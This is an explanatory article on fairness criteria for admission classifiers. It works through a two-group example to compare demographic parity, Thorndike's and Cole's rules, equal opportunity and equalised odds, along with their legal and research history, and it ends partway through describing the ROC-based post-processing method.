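# Fairness criteria for admission classifiers: how applicants are sorted within each protected group, and what each criterion requires

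## How an eligibility classifier sorts applicants within each group

An eligibility classifier is a rule that uses facts about an applicant, such as test scores, family income and home location, to sort the applicant into "eligible" or "not eligible". Colleges, lenders and employers make decisions of this kind, and many now use computers to derive the rule from records of past cases. A fairness criterion requires one statistic, such as the share of applicants who get in, to be equal across protected groups. Protected groups are defined by an attribute, such as race or sex, on which law or policy forbids discrimination.

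Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria. Much of the present debate goes back to a 2016 dispute about criminal courts, when the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest. They argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because it more often overestimated their risk and more often underestimated the risk of white defendants. Other analysts replied that a given score corresponded to the same rearrest rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found that the two claims were compatible because critics and defenders were comparing different quantities. The two sides in an argument about admissions can also end up comparing different quantities unless it is clear which applicants each is counting and out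 of what total.

### From an application to a decision

A college starts with a file of attributes for each applicant. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Lee, Harvey and colleagues used 59,833 applications from four years at a selective American university with an engineering focus. They built a ranking model much like the one its admissions office had been using. Their attributes covered grades and coursework, test scores for those who sent them, activities, intended major, type of school and parents' education. They had no record of family income, so they treated an application fee waiver as a sign of low income.

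The college then needs a label, the recorded fact that the classifier should predict. It could be graduation, first-year grades or a past admission decision. The choice matters because only the label defines "qualified". *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses degree completion in its college example, while Lee, Harvey and colleagues used the university's own past decisions. Labels exist only for earlier applicants, so the college has only the attributes of this year's applicants.

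A learning program produces a score from the files of past applicants. It searches a large family of formulas for one whose outputs come close to those applicants' labels. For a new applicant, the formula gives a number between 0 and 1 which, if all has gone well, can be read as the chance that the applicant is qualified. A score can also come from a simpler rule, such as sorting applicants by grade average. Lee, Harvey and colleagues compared their model with a ranking by highest mathematics course and then by test score.

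The last step is to set a cut-off, so that the college admits applicants at or above it and rejects the rest. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that if admitting an unqualified applicant and rejecting a qualified one count as equally bad, the college makes the fewest mistakes by admitting anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. A college that considers the first mistake worse should set a higher cut-off.

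Selective colleges seldom have that freedom, because their places are limited. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) describes how a college with *q* places ranks all applicants by score and uses the score of the applicant in position *q* as the cut-off. An applicant's result then depends on who else applied, since one more strong applicant displaces the weakest one who would otherwise have got in. Some selection rules can't be reproduced by any single ranking of applicants. The paper gives the example of a programme that fills half its places with the applicants who have the best English scores and the other half with those who have the best mathematics scores among the rest.

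Few colleges let a learned score decide admission by itself. They mostly use it to rank, sort or check files that people also read. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a College Board survey on the 2024–25 cycle, in which 5% of colleges used AI to sort and process applications and 1% used it to score written materials. In the same survey, 35% used a far older kind of eligibility rule, giving automatic or guaranteed admission to at least some applicants who met set criteria. At the university studied in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and no cut-off applied at any stage. Virginia Tech has AI score essays alongside one human reader and brings in a second person if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point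 scale (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). It is unclear how common these uses of AI have become. In September 2026 the US House Committee on Education and Workforce asked Congress's audit office to find out, citing reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it.

A ranking can work like a cut-off even when people make every decision. At the university studied by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, the admissions office wanted to read the top-scoring 20% of applications first, and officers added good candidates to the class as they read. The class could fill up before they reached equally good applicants ranked lower.

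### Qualified and admitted

In admissions, the classifier term "positive" can mean that an applicant is qualified, which is a fact about the applicant, or that the college admitted the applicant, which is a decision and may be mistaken. Kleinberg and colleagues use "positive class" for the people who really have the property in question, and they add that the decision procedure can only estimate who these people are. An applicant can therefore belong to the positive class and still be rejected.

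Using past admission decisions as labels conflates the two meanings. Lee, Harvey and colleagues counted applicants as positive cases if the university had admitted them, with or without conditions. "Qualified" then means "admitted at the time", and a classifier that reproduced every past decision, including the bad ones, would be scored as perfectly accurate.

"Positive" can also refer to the unfavourable outcome. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn a college about students in difficulty, uses completion of the programme within the allowed time as its label. Because such a system is meant to find students who will not complete in time, the study inverted the scores and made at-risk students the positive class. A false positive in that study is a student who would have completed on time but gets a warning flag, whereas in admissions it is an unqualified applicant who gets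 a place. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes the same inversion in lending, where the "positive" borrowers are often the ones who default, and calls it "a frequent source of terminological confusion".

For an admission classifier, the simplest way to avoid confusing an applicant's class with the college's decision is to use different words for each. Qualified applicants are the positive class and unqualified applicants are the negative class, whatever the college decides. The decision is "admitted" or "rejected".

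### Four cells and five rates

Every applicant has one of two labels and receives one of two decisions, so a table of labels against decisions has four cells. Each group has its own table.

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| **Unqualified** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

These standard names are slightly awkward because "positive" and "negative" in them refer to the decision. "True" and "false" indicate whether the decision matched the label. So a false negative is a qualified applicant whom the college rejected.

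With *N* for the number of applicants in the group, the basic rates are these:

| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group in the positive class | (TP + FN) / *N* |
| Admission rate | share of the group with a place | (TP + FP) / *N* |
| True positive rate | share of the group's qualified applicants with a place | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | share of the group's unqualified applicants with a place | FP / (FP + TN) |
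| Precision | share of the group's admitted applicants in the positive class | TP / (TP + FP) |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of qualified applicants who were admitted as their numerator. The true positive rate divides that number by the number of qualified applicants, while precision divides it by the number of admitted applicants. An applicant who knows she is qualified will care about the true positive rate, while a dean who wonders how well this year's entrants will do will care about precision.

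The base rate is the only one of the five that does not depend on the decisions. It connects the others:

admission rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Two groups with different base rates can have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates but different admission rates. Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page on admissions, gives an example with 80 majority applicants, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority applicants, 15 of them qualified. The college admits 14 from the majority and 6 from the minority, all qualified. The true positive rate is 40% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the admission rate is 17.5% in the majority and 30% in the minority.

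### Two groups and five score bands

In a larger example, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and the college has 800 places. The classifier sorts applicants into five score bands. In the top band 90% of applicants are qualified, and in the bands below it 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. These percentages are the same for both groups, but the groups are distributed differently across the bands.

| Chance of being qualified | Applicants from A | Qualified in A | Applicants from B | Qualified in B |
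|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **580** | **1,000** | **420** |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats the chances as exact shares, so exactly 140 of 200 applicants in the 70% band are qualified. The base rate is 58% in group A and 42% in group B. The example doesn't explain this difference. One district may have worse schools, or the label may be a poor measure of what it is meant to measure, but the cause doesn't affect the counts.

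The set-up follows the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people with the same attributes have the same chance of belonging to the positive class whichever group they come from, while the groups differ in how often each set of attributes occurs. A score of this sort has *calibration within groups*. Formally, for every score *s* and every group *g*,

P(qualified | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s*

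Among group A's applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and the same is true in group B. An admissions officer who knows an applicant's score would learn nothing more about the applicant's chances of being qualified from their group. The definition requires that a score mean the same in both groups and that it equal the fraction of applicants with that score who are qualified. The second requirement is minor because, as *Classification* proves, if a score means the same in every group, one can always relabel its values to match those fractions.

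Calibration describes a score band as a whole, not the individual applicants in it. Of the 200 group A applicants in the 70% band, 60 are unqualified, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 140. If anything did, a better score could have used it to separate them.

Real scores are never perfectly calibrated within each group, but they can come close. *Classification* reports a test in which a standard learning method predicted income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness adjustment. The scores were very nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. According to *Classification*, this can be expected whenever the data contain group membership or allow the program to infer it.

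### One cut-off for both groups

The top two bands have 400 applicants each, exactly enough to fill the 800 places, so the college admits everyone in those bands from both groups and rejects everyone else. With 900 places, it would also have to choose 100 of the 400 applicants in the third band by drawing lots, because their scores are identical.

| | A: admitted | A: rejected | B: admitted | B: rejected |
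|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | 410 | 170 | 230 | 190 |
| **Unqualified** | 90 | 330 | 70 | 510 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

In all, 640 qualified applicants get in and 360 do not. The rates are calculated from the counts in the cells. In A, for example, the true positive rate is 410 out of 580 and precision is 410 out of 500.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 58% | 42% |
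| Admission rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| False positive rate | 21.4% | 12.1% |
| Precision | 82% | 76.7% |

Every rate in the table differs between the groups, although the score means the same in both and the college applied the same cut-off to everyone. But the college makes 260 mistakes in each group, so 74% of its decisions are right in both. The totals match because B's distribution over the bands happens to be the reverse of A's. Overall accuracy reveals little here because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. The college turned away 190 qualified applicants in B and 170 in A, and admitted 70 unqualified applicants in B and 90 in A.

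The gaps arise because the two groups' applicants are distributed differently across the score bands. Of A's 580 qualified applicants, 270 are in the top band, nearly half. Only 90 of B's 420 are, and many of the rest have middle scores, where the attributes poorly separate qualified from unqualified applicants, so a qualified applicant from B is less likely to get a place than one from A. Precision depends on the same distribution. A's entrants are 300 people from the 90% band and 200 from the 70% band, which gives a precision of 82%. B's are 100 and 200 from the same bands, which gives 76.7%.

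The true positive rates and the precision figures suggest opposite conclusions about the same 800 decisions. The college missed nearly half of group B's qualified applicants, which suggests that it was hard on the group, but B's entrants are less likely to be qualified than A's, which suggests that it was lenient. At the cut-off, the college treats the groups identically. In each group, the last applicants to get in have a 70% chance of being qualified, and the first to miss out have a 50% chance. The rates, however, are averages over everyone on one side of the cut-off, including applicants far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and warns that it is hard to tell from a gap in error rates alone whether the cause is discrimination or a difference in how the groups' scores are spread.

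Moving the common cut-off changes the size of the gaps without removing them:

| Bands admitted | Places needed | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Precision, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 400 | 46.6% / 21.4% | 7.1% / 1.7% | 90% / 90% |
| Top two | 800 | 70.7% / 54.8% | 21.4% / 12.1% | 82% / 76.7% |
| Top three | 1,200 | 87.9% / 78.6% | 45.2% / 29.3% | 72.9% / 66% |
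| Top four | 1,600 | 98.3% / 92.9% | 78.6% / 53.4% | 63.3% / 55.7% |

As the college becomes less selective, the gap in true positive rates shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 5, and the gap in false positive rates grows from about 5 to about 25. Precision is equal only in the top row, where every entrant has the same score. Once entrants come from more than one band, precision depends on each group's mix of bands. Benger and Ligett note more generally that a single cut-off will usually leave the groups with unequal precision, even when the scores are the true probabilities.

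Each of the best-known fairness criteria applies to a different line of these results. Demographic parity requires equal admission rates, which here are 50% and 30%. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which are 70.7% and 54.8%. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are 21.4% and 12.1%. The college fails all three criteria. However, its score is calibrated within groups, and the college applied the same cut-off to every applicant. We can't tell from the counts alone whether it has wronged anyone in either group.

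## The case for equal admission rates

One view of the example is that the college wronged group B by admitting a smaller share of its applicants. Demographic parity, the criterion behind that view, requires

P(admitted | group = A) = P(admitted | group = B)

The requirement of equal admission rates has several other names, including statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). *Classification* calls it independence, because when it holds, knowing an applicant's group reveals nothing about the decision.

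### Measuring the gap

Real admission rates almost never match exactly, so applying the criterion requires deciding how large a gap to tolerate. One version limits the difference between the rates (20 percentage points in the example), and another sets a minimum for their ratio (30/50, or 0.6, in the example). If the college admits the top one, two, three or four score bands, the difference stays at 20 points but the ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.6, 0.71 and 0.78, so a ratio test is harder for selective colleges to pass.

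The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure applied to everyone alike has put one group at a disadvantage. The finding doesn't prove discrimination. It shifts the burden of proof to the employer, who must then justify the procedure, as Foulds and Pan (2020) explain in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* An employer with the college's ratio of 0.6 would be well below the 80% threshold. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) describe the rule as parity with some leeway and point to evidence that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard limit.

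The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office has since dropped the guidelines from its regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its agenda, the commission projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

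### Equal rates among similar applicants

Overall admission rates can mislead when groups apply to different programs. Foulds and Pan give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. More than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but men had the higher rate overall because women applied more often to the more selective departments.

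Conditional demographic parity handles such cases by comparing only applicants who are alike on some chosen attribute *W*. For every value *w* of that attribute, it requires

P(admitted | *W* = *w*, group = A) = P(admitted | *W* = *w*, group = B)

At Berkeley, *W* would be the department. In the running example, whether the common cut-off satisfies the criterion depends on the choice of *W*. If *W* is the score band, the cut-off satisfies it exactly, because it treats everyone in a band alike. If *W* is the label, the criterion becomes equalised odds.

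*Classification* warns against conditioning on an attribute that is itself the means of discrimination. For example, an employer might demand more education than a job needs because one group has less of it. Comparing only people with the same education would then hide the discrimination. People who defend parity without conditions are in effect making the same complaint about school grades and test scores, the attributes that would explain the gap in admission rates.

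### Why defenders distrust the base rates

In the example, 58% of A's applicants are qualified, compared with 42% of B's. Hertweck and colleagues describe two ways such a difference could arise between groups with the same potential at birth. Schools, family income and connections can turn equal potential into unequal abilities, which they call life's bias. There can also be measurement bias, where abilities are equal but look unequal in tests and records. The argument for equal admission rates despite this difference is that applicants shouldn't lose places because of the schools they were born near or errors in their records, since they control neither.

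Applicants' marks can reflect both biased marking and unequal schooling. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, cites a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. Foulds and Pan illustrate the effect of unequal schooling with an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, in which one of two runners has his legs shackled. By the time the judges notice, he has run 10 yards and his rival 50, so removing the shackles still leaves him 40 yards behind. Similarly, a college that ranks applicants by their present attainments does not correct for the earlier disadvantages that affected those attainments.

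A second defence is that predicting who will graduate is a different task from deciding who should get a scarce public resource. Foulds and Pan argue that fairness may justify departing from the prediction even when it is perfect. A college may want to train doctors for every district, or to have students learn from people unlike themselves, so an applicant's value to the college depends partly on who else gets in. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by measuring merit as what a person adds to the selected set. This measure undermines the idea of one fixed order of merit, but it doesn't specifically support equal admission rates. In the paper's simulations of Norwegian admissions, constraints such as group fairness requirements lowered either the usefulness of the selected set or the paper's measure of meritocracy.

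The third argument is that parity is practical to check, because doing so requires only decisions and group membership. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes this as convenient because the true values are often hard to define, observe or measure, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where a flawed measurement makes the label untrustworthy. A college could check its admission rates on the day it sends out offers, but it would wait years for graduation records and never get them for the people it rejected. It would still need a way to choose applicants within each group. If the label undervalues everyone in B equally, a score learned from it can still rank applicants correctly within B. But if the label mainly undervalues the poorest applicants in B, equal rates for A and B will not help them.

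Hertweck and colleagues tested the general rule that parity is right exactly when groups have equal potential and injustice has caused the differences between them, and they found counterexamples in both directions. In one, discrimination forces mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop a severe disorder. Doctors can predict perfectly who needs the treatment, which has side effects. Equal treatment rates would be absurd here, because they would require mistakes that hurt someone and help nobody. In the other, rescue drones save more people per flight in a dense city than in its suburbs, and injustice did not cause the two groups to live in different places. Hertweck and colleagues still think that people in the suburbs deserve a comparable chance of rescue, balanced against the number of lives saved.

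Admissions are more like the flood case than the clinic case. Most applicants want a place and there aren't enough, so a rejected applicant has a complaint that a healthy patient spared a needless treatment does not. But the flood case supports only a compromise between equal chances and the total good done, and it is persuasive largely because everyone in it needs rescuing equally.

### Four hundred places for each group

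Suppose that the college keeps its 800 places and gives each group 400. In A, it admits the 300 applicants in the top band and draws lots for 100 more from the 70% band. In B, it admits everyone in the top two bands, 300 people, and draws lots for 100 more from the 50% band. On average the results are:

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 58.6% | 66.7% |
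| False positive rate | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Precision | 85% | 70% |

The college now admits 620 qualified applicants, 340 from A and 280 from B. This is 20 fewer than the 640 admitted under the common cut-off, because 100 places have moved from people with a 70% chance of being qualified to people with a 50% chance. Qualified applicants from B now have a better chance of a place than those from A, which reverses the earlier gap.

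Everything above assumes that the label is accurate. Suppose instead that the groups are equally able, and that biased measurement has lowered B's scores without changing the order of its applicants. Each applicant from B then has the same chance of being qualified as the applicant at the same rank in A, so B, like A, has 580 qualified applicants. Under the common cut-off, the college would admit 70.7% of A's qualified applicants and only 46.6% of B's. With 400 places for each group, it would admit 58.6% of the qualified applicants in both. It would admit 680 qualified applicants in total either way, because the 100 people who gain places are as likely to be qualified as the 100 who lose them.

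So the same 800 decisions either lose 20 qualified entrants and overcorrect, or lose none and remove a large injustice, depending on a fact that the college can't learn from its records. Foulds and Pan propose a default for such cases. Wrongly removing a gap harms the advantaged group, which can better bear it, while wrongly leaving a gap harms the disadvantaged one. They conclude that parity is the safer choice when the gap is at least as likely to be unjust as not, provided that little accuracy is lost. This is reasonable for groups as a whole, but the harm falls on individuals. The 100 people from A who lose their places are near the cut-off, and some of them may have had a hard start too. Foulds and Pan also report this complaint, using the example of a runner who is only ten or twenty yards behind and gets no help.

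### How colleges reach equal rates

The direct way to equalize admission rates is to set a separate cut-off for each group, as the 400-place scheme in effect does. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), the most useful decision rule under a parity constraint generally uses group membership both to estimate each applicant's chances and to set the cut-off, although the law may forbid a college to do either.

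Reserved places produce group cut-offs indirectly. India's centrally funded universities reserve 15% of places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes (excluding their better-off families), and 10% for poorer applicants outside those categories. The open places go to the highest-ranked applicants of any background. Each category's reserved places then go to its highest-ranked remaining members, and the score of the last one admitted becomes the category's cut-off.

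A 2012 law requires Brazil's federal universities to reserve at least half the places on each course for applicants from public secondary schools. Half of those places are for applicants from low-income families. The law also sets aside a share of the reserved places for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous applicants, at least as large as their share of the state's population. Each combination of conditions has its own ranking and cut-off. At first, applicants competed only in the category they chose, so someone who scored high enough for an open place could take a reserved one. Since a 2023 reform, everyone competes for the open places first.

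The order matters more than it may seem. Suppose that the college in the example reserves 200 of its 800 places for B:

- If it fills the 600 open places first, 200 of them go to B on average. The reserved places bring B to 400, which is exact parity.
- If it fills the reserved places first, they go to B's 200 strongest applicants, and only 100 others from B then win open places. B ends up with 300, just as it would with no reservation.

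Both countries' systems also tie places to fixed shares or to the population's make-up, while demographic parity compares admissions with applications. Under these systems, a group with few applicants can fill its reserved places and have a much higher admission rate than everyone else.

A more mathematical method changes the scores and leaves a single cut-off in place. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, use optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. They move every group's scores to a common distribution in the middle, chosen to minimise the squared distances from the originals. With a single score and two groups of equal size, this means averaging the scores of applicants with the same rank. The 350th applicant in A has a score of 0.7 and the 350th in B has 0.5, so both get 0.6.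 (The method assumes that scores rarely tie, so the college would first have to add a little random noise to separate people in the same band.)

A setting called θ controls how far the scores move. At θ = 0 they stay where they are, and at θ = 1 the groups' distributions coincide, so any common cut-off gives equal rates. At θ = 0.5, the two applicants would have 0.65 and 0.55. A college could choose θ to pass the four-fifths test, or to express a belief that part of the gap is unjust. Order within each group never changes, but an applicant from one group can overtake a higher-scoring applicant from the other. Zehlike and colleagues note that the method works poorly for small groups, and that if a usually disadvantaged group happens to score above the middle, the adjustment reduces its lead.

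Developers can also promote parity earlier, while the program is learning to score applicants. Foulds and Pan add a penalty for unequal admission rates, then choose the setting that narrows the gap most while keeping, say, 95% of the original accuracy. This usually narrows the gap without closing it.

All of these methods take places from some applicants to give them to others. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, proposes adding places instead. Everyone above the ordinary cut-off gets in, and so does anyone whose score reaches it after a small correction for family disadvantage. In a simulation with 6,377 Korean students and a cut-off at the top tenth, this added four to nine people. Nobody loses a place, but numbers that small would hardly change a group's admission rate.

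### Thorndike's weaker rule

The psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed a compromise in 1971, in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness*, long before computer scientists took up the subject. He noticed that a common cut-off on an imperfect test can give the lower-scoring group a smaller share of places than its share of the people who would succeed. That happens in the example, where B has 42% of the qualified applicants and gets 37.5% of the places. Thorndike's rule makes the two shares equal. In other words, the number of places divided by the number of qualified applicants must be the same in every group:

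(TP + FP) / (TP + FN) is equal across groups

There are 800 places for 1,000 qualified applicants, a ratio of 0.8, so A gets 464 places and B gets 336. The table compares this division with the others, including the smallest change that would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The numbers of qualified entrants are rounded averages.

| Rule | Places, A / B | Ratio of admission rates | True positive rate, A / B | Qualified entrants |
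|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 500 / 300 | 0.60 | 70.7% / 54.8% | 640 |
| Thorndike's rule | 464 / 336 | 0.72 | 66.3% / 59.0% | 633 |
| Four-fifths rule | 444 / 356 | 0.80 | 63.9% / 61.4% | 629 |
| Demographic parity | 400 / 400 | 1.00 | 58.6% / 66.7% | 620 |

Thorndike's rule is equivalent to demographic parity when base rates are equal, and lets admission rates vary with base rates when they differ. It requires a trustworthy label to determine how many people in each group are qualified, so anyone who favours parity because they distrust the label has no reason to accept the rule as a compromise.

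### Careless selection in one group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised four years earlier, and together these objections did much to turn researchers against parity. The first is that a college can satisfy the criterion while choosing well in one group and badly in another. The college in our example could admit A's 400 strongest applicants and pick 400 from B at random. Both admission rates would be 40%, but 85% of A's entrants would be qualified, compared with only 42% of B's. *Classification* points out that B's entrants would then do worse, and that their poor record could become an argument against admitting B's applicants in future. A college could choose this unevenly without malice, since having few past students from B may make it worse at recognising B's good applicants.

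Parity can also hide a lower admission rate for one group's qualified applicants. In Google's admissions example, a college that takes 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants admits 20% of each group, and everyone it admits is qualified. But it admits 46% of the qualified majority applicants and 27% of the qualified minority applicants, because a larger share of the minority applicants are qualified. Parity can hide the exclusion of a subgroup as well. Foulds and Pan quote the case of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It rejects every Black woman, but if all four combinations of race and sex are equally common, its rates are equal by race and by sex.

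Defenders of parity reply that a college that finds it has chosen carelessly within one group should stop doing so. No single criterion catches every abuse, and a college can combine parity with other checks, such as finer groups or a rule that it must take applicants in order of score within each group. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, likewise judges the case against parity "rather weak". The reply shows that careless selection is no reason to abandon equal rates as one requirement among several, but it doesn't show that parity is a sufficient test of fairness. To discover that a group's entrants were badly chosen, someone also has to find out which of them were qualified, and this requires the label that parity was supposed to make unnecessary.

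### The perfect classifier

The second objection is that parity rules out perfect admissions decisions. Suppose that the college had 1,000 places and could tell exactly who was qualified. It would admit the 580 qualified applicants from A and the 420 from B. Under parity, it would have to admit 500 from each, turning away 80 qualified applicants from A and admitting 80 unqualified ones from B. Hardt and colleagues think that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, and they designed their own criteria so that a perfect predictor always satisfies them. It also satisfies Thorndike's rule.

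Defenders answer that such a classifier is perfect only at predicting the label. Foulds and Pan describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London developed around 1980 to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's, and by copying the panel it reduced the chances of women and ethnic minorities. A more accurate program would have copied the panel's prejudice more closely. Where the label is biased in this way, parity is meant to reduce accuracy in predicting it.

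This answer works for measurement bias, where some of the 80 people from B labeled unqualified are in fact qualified. It is much weaker if unequal schooling is the whole explanation, because the label may then be correct and the 80 may be unready for the course, however unjust the reason. Foulds and Pan themselves advise against parity where groups differ in ability for legitimate reasons, but they would not call bad schools a legitimate reason. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) treats parity as an ideal, in that equal rates would arise without intervention if opportunity did not depend on group. Imposing equal rates while schools are unequal requires the further claim that admission is the right point to compensate people for earlier disadvantage. That claim is more plausible for a college that offers its entrants a preparatory year than for one that would let them fail without help.

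## The case for equal error rates

Under the common cut-off, group A's qualified applicants had a better chance of a place than group B's, and giving each group 400 places reversed this gap without closing it. On another view of fairness, this is the gap that matters. An applicant who could do the work has a claim on the college that an unqualified applicant lacks, and her chance of a place shouldn't depend on her group. *Equal opportunity* turns this into a formula:

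P(admitted | qualified, group = A) = P(admitted | qualified, group = B)

*Equalised odds* requires this and also

P(admitted | unqualified, group = A) = P(admitted | unqualified, group = B)

The two criteria compare error rates because a classifier can err by rejecting qualified applicants or by admitting unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues, who named the criteria, also define equalised odds more generally, requiring the decision to be statistically independent of group among people with the same label. This version covers labels with many values, such as a grade average.

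Google recommends equal opportunity where one label is clearly preferred, and equalised odds where it is as important to be right about the other label. Either can be justified in admissions. Equal opportunity addresses the source of most complaints, which is qualified applicants being turned away. Equalised odds also covers unqualified applicants, whom the common cut-off accepted nearly twice as often in group A as in group B.

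Both criteria improve on demographic parity in the two respects that turned researchers against it. A perfect classifier always satisfies both, and they make careless selection in one group difficult. If the college picks B's entrants at random, B's qualified and unqualified applicants all have the same chance, which fails equalised odds unless the college picks at random in A as well. Equal opportunity allows random selection in B, but random selection uses many places. To admit 60% of B's qualified applicants this way, the college would have to admit 600 of B's 1,000 applicants.

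### Cole's rule

Equal opportunity is older than machine learning. In 1973 Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed the same rule under almost the same name, the "equal opportunity model", as a refinement of Thorndike's. Under Thorndike's rule, an unqualified entrant counted towards a group's share of places as much as a qualified one. Cole counted only the qualified entrants. With *X* for the test score, *Y* for later performance and *Y*ₚ for the pass mark, her rule sets cut-offs *X*₁ and *X*₂ so that

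P₁(*X* > *X*₁ | *Y* > *Y*ₚ) = P₂(*X* > *X*₂ | *Y* > *Y*ₚ)

A second equation makes the two groups' entrants add up to the number of places, and together the equations determine both cut-offs.

Cole compared her rule with others in made-up but realistic cases, each with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. In one case, the test predicted performance less well for the minority, whose average performance was also lower. A rule that chose the applicants with the best predicted results admitted nobody from the minority, although about 16 of the 100 could have succeeded. Cole's rule admitted 17 minority applicants but lowered the expected share of all entrants who would succeed from 81% to 75%. Cole considered this a modest sacrifice, especially for a public university.

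Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace equalised odds to 1976, when Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered it in a journal issue devoted to fair selection. They treated it as a possibility to explore but did not propose it. Research on such definitions then nearly stopped. In 2001 Cole herself called the results of the effort "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no agreed method.

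### Who pays for poor prediction

Cole's case with no minority entrants illustrates the other main argument for equal error rates. When a test predicts poorly for a group, the best estimate for each member stays close to the group's average, because the test gives little reason to move it. If that average is below the cut-off, a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted performance leaves out the group's qualified members because its test identifies them poorly. Cole's rule requires the college to make up for the bad test by admitting more of the group's applicants, and to accept weaker entrants until it finds a better test.

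Hardt and colleagues make the same argument in terms of incentives, since an institution can invest in better prediction and applicants can't. In the running example, suppose that a new test could identify exactly which of B's 200 applicants in the 50% band are qualified. Under the common cut-off, the test would raise the number of qualified entrants from 640 to 670, a gain of 30. Under equal opportunity, it would raise the number from 627 to 670, a gain of 43. Equal opportunity would then no longer reduce the number of qualified entrants, because the college would admit 670 under either rule.

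However, the argument fits lending better than admissions. A lender that must approve more borrowers from a badly predicted group makes less profit, but it doesn't have to refuse anyone else. A college with 800 places has to take each extra place from another applicant. Moving from the common cut-off to equal opportunity admits, on average, 33.2 more of B's qualified applicants and 46.5 fewer of A's. The college loses about 13 qualified entrants overall, but the people in A who would have got in also lose out, and they can't improve the test either.

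### From curves to cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the training of the score alone and changes only the decisions based on it. The college needs each applicant's score and group, together with past records that show how scores and labels go together in each group. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each group, it works out the false positive rate and true positive rate at every cut-off and plots them as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The points form a curve, known as the ROC curve. Admitting the top band puts A at (7.1%, 46.6%), and admitting the top two puts it at (21.4%, 70.7%). The same cut-offs put B at (1.7%, 21.4%) and (12.1%, 54.8%).
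2. It fills in the points it can reach by mixing cut-offs. If it tosses a coin for each applicant from A and applies the first cut-off on heads and the second on tails, it lands halfway between A's two points, at (14.3%, 58.6%). Mixtures of this kind reach everything between the curve and the diagonal, where a pure lottery would put the group.
3. It overlays the groups' regions. Any point in the overlap is a pair of error rates that the college could give to both groups.
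4. It picks the best point in the overlap, given how bad it considers each kind of mistake. This point is always on the upper left edge, which follows whichever group's curve is lower at that stage.
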